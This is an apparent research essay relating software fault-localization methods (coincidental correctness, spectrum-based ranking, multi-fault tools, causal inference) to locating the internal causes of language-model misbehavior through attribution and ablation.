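*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example of the strong form. A function should add 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3. If the result is positive, the function then returns the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 4, it computes 12 instead of 6 and returns 0 instead of 2, so the test fails. For an input of 5, it computes 15 instead of 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes.

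The division hides the error because it reduces many numbers to only four remainders. Dividing the number of possible inputs to a statement by the number of possible outputs gives an estimate of this loss of information. A statement that turns five values into two has a ratio of 2.5. Comparisons have high ratios too, since "is x positive?" has the same answer for 7 and 15.

### How common it is in programs

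To count such tests, Abou Assi and colleagues added two checkers to the code for each of the 395 faults in Defects4J. The weak checker printed a message whenever a test reached the fault. The strong checker printed one only if the program's state was wrong there. The researchers used the developers' fix to work out when the state was wrong. For example, one fault was in a function that searches for one piece of text inside another, ignoring capitalization. Its strong checker ran the repaired search alongside the faulty one and reported any difference in their results. Students wrote the checkers, and two of the researchers independently validated each one.

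The test suites contained 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones, or 38.1 strong cases and 60.5 weak ones per failing test. Most of the strong and weak cases came from the Closure compiler, and without it the ratios fall to 7.2 and 8.3. Most tests in these suites never entered the faulty method. Of those that did, 30 percent were strong cases and 47 percent were weak ones, or 31 and 36 percent without Closure.

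*From Sparse to Structured* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses Defects4J and classes 17.8 percent of the passing tests as coincidentally correct. It lists many more failing tests for Closure than the earlier count does. For the other five projects, the two counts are similar, with 15.5 coincidentally correct tests per failing test in the earlier count and 18.8 in the later one.

Abou Assi and colleagues also found that coincidental correctness was more common in tests that ran more of the program. In cases of strong coincidental correctness, the path from the fault to the output tended to be longer than in failing tests and to contain more conditions and remainder operations.

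They used two other Java programs, JTidy and NanoXML, to find out where the errors disappeared. For nine faulty versions, they compared the state just before the faulty function returned with the state in the fixed version. In all 464 strong cases, the state was still wrong at that point, so the error disappeared later, in other code. The comparison included the function's local variables, which other code generally can't read, so some of those errors may never have left the function.

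Jahangirova and colleagues found far fewer hidden errors, meaning incorrect states with no visible effect. They generated many new runs for each of 386 Defects4J faults, aiming for 1,000, and compared the faulty and fixed versions. When they tested single methods, the rate of hidden errors was negligible for real faults (reported as 0 percent) and 3.7 percent for mutants, another sign that planted faults can behave differently from real ones. When they ran the whole Closure compiler on JavaScript files, the rate for real faults was 11.4 percent.

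The two studies' results probably differ partly because the studies define a visible error differently. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything that other code could observe after the method finished. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on the existing tests, which may check only part of a result. If a function returns a wrong date and a correct price, a test that checks only the price will pass. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a model's completions only for dangerous medical advice will mark a completion as harmless even if it contains terrible financial advice.

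High counts don't necessarily ruin a ranking. *How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?* (2021) measured the effect on 52 scoring formulas. The harm was strong for 11 and mild for 37, including the nine most popular or effective. The effect is often mild, probably because a passing test that runs the fault also runs much of the code around it, which lowers the scores of nearby lines too. Test t1, for example, lowers the scores of lines 3 and 5 as well as line 6. Another line ranks above the fault only if it runs in the failing tests but in fewer of the passing ones.

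### A symptom that outranks the cause

A language model could easily contain a component that fits this description. Suppose a researcher collects 20 bad completions and 100 harmless ones. One latent causes the bad completions and is active in all 20, but it is also active in 80 of the harmless ones. A second latent, in a later layer, reflects that a bad answer is coming but has no effect on it. This symptom is active in 18 of the bad completions and in 2 of those 80 harmless ones. A third latent is active whenever the conversation is in English, which is the case for all 120 completions.

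The table gives the Ochiai scores for these invented numbers. The last two columns give the scores if the researcher discards the 80 harmless completions in which the cause was active, or relabels them as bad.

| Latent | Active in bad completions | Active in harmless completions | Ochiai | After discarding 80 | After relabeling 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 20 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 0.447 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
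| Symptom | 18 of 20 | 2 of 100 | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.447 |
| English | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 0.408 | 0.707 | 0.913 |

The cause starts with a score of 20 / √(20 × 100) = 0.447, and the symptom with 18 / √(20 × 20) = 0.9. A developer who read the list from the top would investigate the symptom first, and changing it would not fix anything.

The cause could be active in a harmless completion for several reasons. A latent for reckless advice might be active when a user asks for the capital of France, but later layers might not use it, which resembles the weak form. In another completion, the latent might push the model toward a bad answer while other components push harder against it. This resembles the strong form.

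Chance is another reason a completion can be harmless even when the latent that causes bad answers is active, because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. The latent is active in 100 of the 120 completions, and 20 of those 100 are bad. This is the expected result if the latent raises the probability of a bad answer to 20 percent whenever it is active. In that case, the 80 harmless completions are not evidence against the latent, because it raised the probability in those too.

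A latent is inactive on many prompts, but in most models every prompt passes through every layer. If the fault is in a layer's weights, every harmless completion was produced using that layer too. All the layers therefore have the same Ochiai score, and discarding some of the harmless completions can't separate them.

Coincidental correctness may well be common in language models. Each completion tests the whole model, and the last step turns a long list of numbers into a single token, so many different internal states produce the same text. However, this is an argument by analogy, and all the rates above come from programs.

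In the bit-flip experiment by Karamat and colleagues, every exam question passed through a damaged layer, yet the smaller model still answered 3.2 percent correctly. Those answers were coincidentally correct in the software sense, because the fault was active but didn't make them wrong. The 3.2 percent is an indirect measure of how often this happens in a language model. A subtler fault would leave many more answers correct, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary misbehavior.

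### Discarding, relabeling and clustering

Discarding the 80 completions puts the cause first in the table, but only because the researcher already knew which latent was the cause. Someone who suspected the English latent could discard every harmless completion in which that latent was active, and its score would rise to 1.0. Any latent that is active in all the bad completions can reach a perfect score this way, so the researcher's reason for discarding a completion can't depend on the latent being active in it.

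Discarding coincidentally correct tests may not improve the ranking, even when every such test is identified correctly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Study*, examined 7,528 programs that each contained several faults. They knew where the faults were, so they could identify these tests without error. Discarding them all made localization less accurate. In one comparison using Ochiai, the share of faults found in the top 1 percent of statements fell from 6.4 to 5.8 percent.

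Discarding coincidentally correct tests helped when the tests executed only the fault the researchers were looking for. It did harm when the tests executed only other faults, because such tests lower the scores of the correct lines they run without lowering the score of the fault in question. In the 2021 comparison of 52 formulas, discarding them also worsened the results for a considerable number of programs.

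Wu and colleagues also describe a milder approach, which keeps the suspected tests but gives them less weight. In the invented example, giving each of the 80 completions a weight of one quarter would raise the cause's score to 0.707, still below the symptom's 0.936. A small adjustment is safer if the researcher is wrong about the suspected completions, but it may not correct the ranking.

Relabeling keeps the suspected tests and changes their result from pass to fail. In the table, it separates the cause from the symptom much more clearly than discarding does. It also raises the English latent's score from 0.408 to 0.913, because that latent was active in all 80 relabeled completions. A researcher who relabels completions adds failures that nobody observed, so anything those completions have in common becomes more suspicious.

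*Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2018) gives a software example of the same problem. A function returns the sum, the quotient or the larger of two numbers, depending on a setting. One faulty line computes the larger number incorrectly. Three passing tests execute that line but set the function to return the sum or the quotient, so the error doesn't affect the result.

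The faulty line has a Tarantula score of 0.67, below a correct line with 0.75. Relabeling the three tests raises the faulty line's score to 1.0. But the two correct lines that select the sum and the quotient also rise from 0 to 1.0, tying with the faulty line, because only the relabeled tests execute them.

A researcher needs to identify the suspected tests before discarding or relabeling them. In *FPA-Debug*, Feyzi, Nikravan and Parsa (2016) group tests that execute similar parts of the program, and relabel any passing test that is grouped with failing tests. They assume that a passing test that behaves like a failing test has probably executed the same fault.

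Newer tools use machine learning to identify coincidentally correct tests. Xie and colleagues compared four of them on Defects4J. On average, the best tool found 83 percent of the coincidentally correct tests, and about 80 percent of the tests it flagged were coincidentally correct. Another tool found only 23 percent of the coincidentally correct tests.

Clustering may be particularly risky for language models. Latent attribution and activation patching compare pairs of nearly identical runs so that the relevant difference stands out. A clustering method would tend to group both runs together and mark the good one as suspect. Discarding it would remove the most informative comparison, and relabeling it would give both runs the same label, hiding the difference the researcher wanted to explain.

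### A checker for a language model

Abou Assi and colleagues could write a strong checker because the developers' fix showed what the correct state should be. An evaluator who has planted a fault in a model is in a similar position, because they can compare the faulty model with the original.

The invented model that recommends a brand of tea for headaches has its fault in layer 12, and it failed to mention the tea for 30 of the 200 headache prompts. For each of the 30, the evaluator can run the original model on the same text and compare the activations that leave layer 12 in the two models. The prompt is a weak case if the activations are almost the same and a strong case if they clearly differ, because a clear difference means the altered layer had an effect that didn't reach the answer. The activations will rarely match exactly, so the evaluator has to decide how large a difference counts.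 Differences on prompts unrelated to headaches would be a reasonable baseline.

The evaluator can make this comparison without giving the tool under test access to the original model. The score could then report the tool's performance separately for when the harmless completions contain many weak or strong cases.

A natural failure may have no correct model to compare with, but the researcher can instead intervene on the suspected component in the harmless runs. For each of the 80 harmless completions in the illustration, this means replacing the causal latent's activation with its average and measuring how the probability of a bad answer changes.

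Suppose turning off the latent lowers the probability of a bad answer from 20 percent to 1 percent in 60 of the 80 harmless cases and leaves it at 1 percent in the other 20. In the 60 cases, the latent was making a bad answer more likely, and the harmless result was luck. In the other 20, it had no measurable effect. The researcher could then rerun those 20 with the latent raised to its usual level in bad completions. If bad answers become more likely, the latent was probably too weak before. If nothing changes, it may need some other condition that those prompts don't meet.

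Discarding only the 60 completions would raise the cause's Ochiai score to 0.707, still below the symptom's. The researcher therefore has to apply the same intervention to the symptom. Replacing the symptom's activation wouldn't change the probability of a bad answer in any completion, because the symptom only reflects what other components are doing. Using the intervention only to defend a favored suspect would introduce the same bias as discarding the completions that count against that suspect.

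If removing the component doesn't change the answer, the test is inconclusive, since a backup component may have taken over. A large change can also mislead, because disturbing almost any strongly active latent might affect the answer. The researcher should repeat the test with randomly chosen latents that are about equally active.

The compute required depends on how the researcher measures the probability. Testing 100 latents on 80 completions takes 8,000 interventions. If the researcher tracks the probability of one fixed bad answer, each intervention takes one forward pass. Sampling 50 new completions per intervention would mean generating 400,000 completions. Tracking a fixed answer takes much less compute, but it can miss a latent that promotes the same misbehavior in different words.

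### What gradient attribution solves

A defender of latent attribution could object that the example applies only to tools that rank components by activity. Attribution also accounts for influence, so a latent that is active but has no influence scores zero. The symptom would drop to the bottom of the list, and the cause would not be ranked lower just for being active in 80 harmless completions.

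This answers the counting problem well and is a strong reason to prefer attribution over activation difference. But it doesn't deal with every harmless run that contains the effects of a fault. The good completion whose score the method subtracts also comes from the misbehaving model, so the fault may have influenced it too.

Suppose a latent that makes the model reckless in general has an attribution score of 1.2 for a completion with dangerous advice and 0.9 for one with careless but harmless advice, a difference of 0.3. A later latent that passes on the specific dangerous suggestion scores 1.0 and 0.1, a difference of 0.9. The later latent ranks first because the completion treated as good also contains much of the recklessness that the researcher is trying to locate.

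The gradient estimate can also miss a cause when the network responds nonlinearly. For example, suppose a later component switches on fully when its input exceeds 1, and a latent supplies an input of 5. Lowering the input slightly makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the latent would switch the component off.

Influence alone doesn't identify a fault either. In mutation-based localization, changing a correct statement can alter the result of a failing test, which makes that statement look suspicious. *FLIMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to recognize these misleading changes and reduce their effect on the ranking. It ranked 96 of 395 Defects4J faults first, compared with an average of 52 for the baseline methods. The improvement suggests that misleading interventions are a substantial problem in programs, even for tools that don't rely on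 mere presence.

A user of latent attribution can look for the subtraction problem by keeping the scores for the bad and good completions separate. In the example of reckless advice, the general latent ranks first on the bad completion alone, with 1.2 against 1.0, but second on the difference. A latent that ranks much higher without the subtraction could be an ordinary one that supports any fluent answer, or a cause that was also active in the good completion. To help distinguish the two, the researcher could replace the latent's activation in further harmless runs and check whether bad answers become less likely.

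## When a failure has several causes

A true cause can rank low because harmless runs are misleading, or because the failures have more than one cause. Two faults may produce different failures, so each explains only part of the evidence. One fault may hide another or make its effects worse. A failure may also have redundant causes, any one of which is enough to produce it. Developers usually can't tell in advance which of these applies. As *Debugging in Parallel* (2007) notes, they know how many tests failed, but not whether one fault or many caused the failures.

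### Different faults behind different failures

In a constructed example, fault A causes 10 of 20 bad completions and fault B causes the other 10. Neither is active in any harmless completion. A third component causes none of the bad completions but is active in all 20 of them and in 15 harmless ones. The table gives the Ochiai scores.

| Component | All 20 failures | The ten that A caused | Ten chosen at random |
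|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 0.707 | 1.0 | 0.707 |
| Fault B | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Innocent component | 0.756 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Fault A never occurs without a failure, but it scores only 10 / √(20 × 10) = 0.707 because it is absent from B's failures. The fault-free component scores 20 / √(20 × 35) = 0.756 and ranks first. If the developer separates the failures by cause and ranks the components using only A's ten failures, A scores 1.0 and the fault-free component scores 0.632.

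As a check, the last column assumes a random sample with five failures from each fault. The innocent component's score drops to 0.632 there too, because its 15 harmless activations count for more when there are fewer failures. A meaningless split can therefore rank A first. Only the rise in A's score to 1.0 suggests that the developer grouped the failures correctly, and it isn't evidence of that if the developer used A's activity to form the groups.

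Software tools usually group failing tests that execute similar parts of the program. Chatterjee, Campos and colleagues, in *Augmenting Automated Spectrum Based Fault Localization for Multiple Faults* (2023), caution that tests which trigger the same fault may not execute similar parts. For a language model, a developer could group the completions by content, putting dangerous medical advice in one group and insults in another. This grouping can go wrong because one latent may contribute to two kinds of misbehavior, and two faults may produce the same kind. Small groups also make the scores noisier.

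### What happens as faults accumulate

DiGiuseppe and Jones (2014), in *Fault density, fault types, and spectra-based fault localization*, measured how well Ochiai locates faults in programs with one to 17 of them. They used six C programs of about 500 to 14,000 lines. For each program, they started with a randomly chosen fault and added others one at a time, then repeated this with new sequences. This produced 72,017 faulty versions and more than 1.6 billion test runs. Some of the faults were mutants. The paper extends their 2011 study, which covered half as many programs and at most ten faults.

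Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a tool could find one particular fault, and many concluded that additional faults made the rankings nearly useless. DiGiuseppe and Jones also recorded the ranking position of whichever fault was easiest to find. A programmer had to examine about 4 percent of the program to reach it when there was one fault and about 6 percent when there were 17.

The other faults became much harder to find. In a text-editing program with 17 faults, the fourth-easiest took more than five times as much searching as the easiest. When there were many faults, most of them scored lower than the average correct line. Once there were six faults, more than 80 percent of the versions contained at least one that took at least ten times as much searching as before.

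Some faults could no longer be found, because another fault changed the program's path so that no failing test reached them. This happened twice in one sequence for the compression program gzip. Adding an eighth fault to gzip made two of the existing faults harder to find and two others easier. The two easier ones moved from about 30 percent of the way down the list to about 5 percent. DiGiuseppe and Jones tried four ways of classifying the faults, but none predicted which faults would interfere with others.

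Their results favor fixing the top-ranked fault, rerunning the tests and ranking again. Each repair may expose hidden faults, which a programmer could mistake for damage done by the repair. The same could happen with a language model. If one fault made the model refuse every medical question and another made its medical advice dangerous, the dangerous advice would appear only after developers removed the refusals.

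Interpretability researchers do not seem to have run an equivalent experiment, in which they plant more and more faults in one model and track each fault's rank. Karamat and colleagues took a small step toward it by damaging two layers at once, and their tool found both.

### Ranking again without repairing anything

Repairing and rerunning is slow, particularly if every repair means more training. Two software tools simulate the process using only the existing test results. The first is FLITSR, which *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* introduced. It looks for a small set of program elements that accounts for every failing test:

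1. Rank the elements with an ordinary formula such as Ochiai, and select the top one.
2. Remove every failing test that executed it, but keep all the passing tests.
3. Rank again, and continue until no failing tests remain.
4. Go back through the selected elements from last to first. Drop an element if the ones already kept account for all of its failing tests.
5. Move the remaining elements to the top of the list, in the order in which they were selected.

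The paper's example is a small program that counts the types of characters in a string and then decides whether the string is a word, a number or neither. Lines 6, 9 and 23 are faulty, but Ochiai ranks line 12 first, even though that line is correct. Only three tests execute line 12, and all three fail because the fault in line 9 sends them there.

FLITSR also selects line 12 first. It then selects lines 22 and 23, which always run together, followed by line 6 and line 9. Going back through these selections in reverse order, it keeps line 9, which ran in all three of line 12's failing tests and in one more. Because line 9 already accounts for those three tests, FLITSR drops line 12 when it returns to it. A programmer would expect to examine 6.5 correct lines before reaching the last fault with Ochiai alone, and 0.5 with FLITSR.

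FLITSR can miss the real faults when a non-faulty component is active in every failure. In the example with faults A and B, it would select the non-faulty component first and remove all 20 failures, leaving none to reveal A or B. This could happen often in language models, because they have many components that are active on nearly every prompt. A variant called FLITSR* sets the first group of suspects aside and repeats the procedure on the other elements, so it would select A and B in the second round.

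The evaluation used 75,000 program versions with up to 32 injected faults and 326 versions from Defects4J with up to 14 real faults. Many old versions in Defects4J contained faults that developers discovered only later, and researchers exposed them by running later tests on the older code. With 32 injected faults and Ochiai as the base formula, FLITSR* reduced wasted effort from 6.7 to 3.2 methods for the first fault found, and from 104 to 49 for the median fault.

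The results for real faults are less consistent. The table shows how many correct methods a programmer would examine before reaching the first fault and the median fault, again with Ochiai as the base formula.

| Project | First: Ochiai | First: FLITSR | First: FLITSR* | Median: Ochiai | Median: FLITSR | Median: FLITSR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 7.1 |
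| Closure | 108.1 | 97.2 | 48.4 | 922.6 | 924.9 | 643.3 |
| Lang | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Math | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Time | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 254.7 | 187.1 | 19.3 |

The paper's abstract reports 30 to 90 percent less wasted effort, but in its detailed results, the reduction for the first fault falls in that range only for Chart and Math. For Time, both versions of the tool doubled the effort needed to find the first fault, although FLITSR* greatly reduced the effort for the median fault. FLITSR* therefore seems most useful for finding many of the faults rather than just any one.

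ARTEMIS, the tool Chatterjee and colleagues built, considers each of the top suspects separately at every step instead of choosing one. It assumes the suspect has been repaired, relabels the failing tests that executed it as passing, and ranks the elements again. It repeats this with the new rankings up to a set limit, then gives each element the highest score it reached in any ranking.

This works well on faults A and B. Treating either one as repaired raises the other's score to 1.0. Treating the innocent component as repaired leaves no failures, so ARTEMIS ignores that possibility. The innocent component keeps its score of 0.756 and falls to third place.

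Across 1,526 faults in Defects4J programs, ARTEMIS improved the EXAM score over six standard formulas by a mean of 17 percent and a median of 14 percent. It ranked 31 percent of the faults in the top five, compared with 26 percent for Ochiai, and both ranked 8 percent first.

### Causes that can replace each other

Regrouping the failures doesn't help when two causes are present in the same failure and either alone would produce it. In another invented case, a model gives bad advice in 60 percent of its answers to a set of prompts. Ablating latent A or latent B alone leaves the rate at 60 percent, but ablating both lowers it to 5 percent. A tool that ablates one latent at a time would give both a score of zero and rank them alongside latents that have no effect.

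The next table compares this case with two others. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Relationship | Rate with A ablated | Rate with B ablated | Rate with both ablated | Sum of separate effects | Actual joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | 35 percent | 30 percent | 5 percent | 55 | 55 |
| Either is enough | 60 percent | 60 percent | 5 percent | 0 | 55 |
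| Both are needed | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 110 | 55 |

Adding up the individual scores gives the right total only in the first row. When either latent is enough to cause the failure, the sum is zero, and when both are needed, it is twice the actual effect. Latents that amplify each other fall between the first row and the last.

Gradient-based attribution has the same problem. It scores each latent while the other is still active, so both redundant latents can score close to zero. The sum of the top ten attribution scores therefore does not reliably predict the effect of removing those ten latents.

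### Self-repair

In the invented case, the second latent was active all along. Language models also have components that contribute more after an ablation than before. Researchers reported such "backup heads" in GPT-2, an early language model, in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied the behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

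One experiment ablated a single layer at the last token of each prompt, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The experiment compared two measures of the layer's importance to the most likely next token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that token's logit. The total effect is how much the ablation changes the logit, including through changes in later layers.

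If later layers didn't compensate, the total effect would normally be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer can also disrupt components that depend on it. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. On one prompt, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

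At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2.0 to a logit would appear to contribute only 0.6 when ablated. A layer that contributes 0.8 and has no backup would rank above it. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant. They add that ablation still provides some information, because the repair is usually incomplete.

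Comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect can help find backups. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the researcher should run a second test that also ablates the later components that changed in response to the first ablation. The direct effect alone is a poor basis for ranking components, because early layers affect the output almost entirely through later ones.

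These early results come from older models recalling facts correctly, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, not heads or latents. The results don't show how often misbehavior has a backup mechanism. Later studies, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), also examined self-repair under ablation.

More recently, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect that occurs without ablation. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. When they changed the strength of one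 layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

Ablating a latent may therefore also remove part of the correction that would have followed, making the latent look less influential than its direct contribution suggests. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, even though it has backup heads, so the correction and the backup heads are probably separate mechanisms.

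Self-repair also makes it harder to say which component is responsible for a failure. A developer needs to find the component that acted in the intact model to explain a past failure, but also needs to know about any backup that would take over from it to prevent the next one.

### Ablating groups

Ablating components in groups is the obvious way to find redundant causes, but the number of groups grows quickly. For 100 latents, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Testing every pair on 80 completions would take 396,000 forward passes, compared with 8,000 for testing each latent alone. A large autoencoder with two million latents has about two trillion pairs.

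Starting with a large group and shrinking it takes far fewer tests. The researcher ablates all 100 candidates at once. If the misbehavior continues, the candidates don't include enough of its causes. If it stops, the researcher restores the latents one at a time, and ablates a latent again only if restoring it brings the misbehavior back. This takes 101 tests of the model on the chosen prompts and leaves a set with no unnecessary latents, much like the fourth step of FLITSR.

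When either of two latents is enough to cause the failure, the search ends with both. If the failure needs both, ablating either one prevents it, so the search ends with only the one the researcher restored last. Repeating the search with the latents restored in several random orders would reveal the alternatives.

Ablating 100 latents at once can also stop the bad advice by damaging the model so badly that it can't give coherent advice. The researcher therefore has to check that the model still answers ordinary questions, and should compare the result with ablating random groups of equally active latents.

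### When there is no short list

All these methods assume that a fairly small set of components is responsible for a failure. A skeptic can object that a model's behavior may instead come from thousands of small contributions, none of which deserves to be called the cause. Eniser and colleagues raised a similar objection about single neurons.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the causes of a model's behavior are compact or spread out. Arora and colleagues traced one trained behavior to 1 or 2 percent of a model's weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, that would be 70 to 140 million, far too many for a person to inspect. Wang and colleagues, however, found individual latents that strongly controlled misalignment. Both kinds of result can be true of the same behavior, because a cause spread across neurons may be compact as a latent, and the reverse is also possible.

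Real software faults aren't always compact either, since most fixes in Defects4J cover several statements. But a programmer can read ten statements and understand how they fit together, which is not possible with millions of weights.

A researcher can test how concentrated a behavior is by ablating more and more components, starting with the top-ranked ones. In one hypothetical model with 10,000 components, ablating the top ten removes 90 percent of the misbehavior. In another, the same reduction requires ablating the top 3,000, or 8,000 in random order. The second ranking is still much better than a random order, and a developer can use it to see which parts of the model contribute most and where an intervention would disturb the fewest components. But it doesn't identify a fault, and a Top-10 score would be meaningless for it.

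This curve can start slowly even when only a few components cause the misbehavior. If two latents are redundant and rank 5th and 400th, the misbehavior will continue until the researcher has ablated 400 components, then stop abruptly. Restoring the components one at a time would show that only two of the 400 mattered.

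## Testing whether the named component caused the failure

The claim that a latent caused a model's misbehavior can mean several things, and no single experiment supports all of them. If the misbehavior stops when a researcher ablates the latent, that result doesn't support every version of the claim.

### Four claims about a component

The weakest claim is that a component is more active when the model fails than when it succeeds. Recorded activations are enough to show this.

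A stronger claim is that the component is necessary for the failure, meaning that removing it from the failing run would prevent the failure. Researchers test this by ablating the component or by patching in its activation from a successful run.

To test the separate claim that the component can produce the failure, researchers activate the component in a harmless run through steering or patching. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines sufficiency strictly, as the behavior occurring when only that component is active. In practice the rest of the network keeps running, so a positive result shows that the component is sufficient in combination with the model's other activity.

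A developer investigating an incident usually wants to know whether the component actually caused this particular failure. For that to be true, the component must have been active during that run, and its activity must have helped produce the output.

Five invented latents show how these claims come apart. Each row describes one latent in a model that has just given dangerous advice.

| Latent | Accompanies such failures | Failure stops without it | Activating it produces the failure | Helped produce this failure |
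|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers that a bad answer is coming | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supports any fluent answer | No | Yes | No | Only as a background condition |
| Promotes reckless advice, but was at zero in this run | No | No | Yes | No |
| Promotes reckless advice, with an equally strong backup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promotes reckless advice, with no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The latent that was at zero would look impressive in a steering experiment, although it had nothing to do with the incident. The fluency latent would look impressive in an ablation experiment, because removing it would stop the model from writing coherent sentences of any kind, including dangerous ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a patched component "the" mechanism of a behavior when the experiment shows neither that the component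 is necessary nor that other components wouldn't work as well.

The latent with a backup is harder to test, because removing it changes nothing. Computer scientists have a theory for such cases called actual causality, which treats a cause as a minimal set of parts such that changing all of them would have changed the outcome. A part's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. A latent with no backup has a responsibility of 1. If either of two latents is enough for the failure, a researcher has to change both to prevent it, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The fluency latent also has a responsibility of 1, so the theory doesn't by itself separate a fault from a background condition.

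### Confounding in program spectra

Ochiai and similar formulas only measure whether running a statement correlates with failure. Showing that the statement caused the failure is harder because of confounding, in which a third factor affects both whether the statement runs and whether the program fails.

Suppose a program has a faulty branch. Of 100 test runs, 40 enter the branch, and 20 of those fail. A harmless statement inside the branch executes in 30 of the 40 runs, of which 15 fail. The program fails in 50 percent of the runs that execute the statement and in only 7 percent (5 of 70) of those that don't. But among runs that enter the branch, the failure rate is 50 percent with or without the statement, so the branch accounts for the whole difference.

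Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) brought this kind of adjustment to debugging in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*. To choose which variables to hold fixed, they applied the back-door criterion, a rule from causal inference, to the program's dependence graph, which records which statements control or supply values to others. They then used a linear model to estimate how much executing a statement raises the chance of failure, holding fixed whether the program had reached the condition that controls that statement. Baah (2012) concluded in *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* that the existing formulas find the elements most associated with failures, not the causes.

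A bug in the Closure compiler shows the effect on real code. The compiler should print a caret under the column where an error occurred, but it omitted the caret for some columns because a condition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Only two of 6,050 tests failed. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) found in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* that Ochiai gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other items and ranked it 17th.

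Their own method, UniVal, records the values of variables and conditions. For each one, it trains a model to predict whether a run would have failed had the value been different, while holding fixed the variables that determine that value. UniVal ranked the faulty condition 5th and a correct loop condition inside the branch 18th. When the researchers stopped adjusting the loop condition's score for the faulty condition, the loop condition rose to 14th and the faulty condition fell to 16th.

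This supports the case for adjustment, but the faulty condition's score also dropped, from 0.086 to 0.005, even though the described change applied only to the loop condition's model. The data included only two failures, so some of the reversal may be noise. Tests on 17 Java programs provide stronger evidence. UniVal had a worse EXAM score than a competing technique in only seven of 119 comparisons, and an improved version of the 2010 method usually came second.

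Confounding affects language models in the same way. Medical prompts could both activate a latent for drug names and lead a badly trained model to give dangerous advice. Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt holds the topic fixed, but an earlier component could still both activate the latent and cause the bad answer. Statistical adjustment is harder in a language model than in a program because a component in a late layer receives input from everything before it, while a program statement typically uses a few variables.

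When a researcher intervenes by setting a component's activation directly, earlier components no longer determine it, so they can't create a spurious association between it and the failure. This gives the researcher a considerable advantage over software researchers who have only a record of past runs.

### Responsibility scores for code

Mutation-based tools also intervene, but Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, argue that they still score statements by counting correlated changes in test results. Their tool, SoftRex, treats each piece of code as a variable and each mutation as an intervention on it. Its score for a statement starts from the degree of responsibility. A mutation that changes how a test fails, for example by raising a different error, can earn at most half the credit of one that makes the test pass. The tool then adjusts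 the score:

score = responsibility × share of passing tests that still pass / (1 + λ × size of the change)

A mutation that repairs the failing test but breaks 30 of 100 passing tests keeps 70 percent of its credit. The constant λ sets how strongly the tool penalizes large changes. Each statement receives the score of its highest-scoring mutation.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared SoftRex with eight existing formulas on 827 real bugs from Defects4J, giving every formula the same mutations. The table shows the strongest competitor (BLMu) and simpler versions of SoftRex.

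| Formula | Bugs ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| BLMu | 89 | 0.301 |
| Responsibility alone | 50 | 0.269 |
| With the penalty for broken tests | 75 | 0.335 |
| With both penalties | 103 | 0.349 |

The full version also placed 301 bugs in the top ten, compared with 270 for BLMu, though its mean rank was slightly worse (48.1 compared with 45.6). Responsibility alone did not beat BLMu on mean reciprocal rank, so the improvement came from asking what else a change breaks and how drastic the change is. Both questions apply directly to ablating a model's components.

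The comparison provides less evidence about backups and other interacting causes. Every mutation changed a single line, so the tool never had to attribute a failure to a statement when only a joint change could prevent that failure. A second experiment used a guided search that can change several lines at once. The search needed about 2.6 times fewer mutations. Its mean reciprocal rank was better than that of the single-line mutations on two of four projects but far worse on the other two, falling from 0.482 to 0.018 on one of them.

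*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) intervenes on the input instead. It slightly alters a failing test to generate similar tests, some of which pass, and uses the differences to explain the failure. Matched prompts in activation patching serve much the same purpose.

### When the cheap estimate is wrong

Attribution patching only estimates the effect of changing a component's activation, because it assumes that the gradient, the slope of the output, stays the same as the activation moves to its new value.

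Zhang and Wang write the true effect as a series:

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

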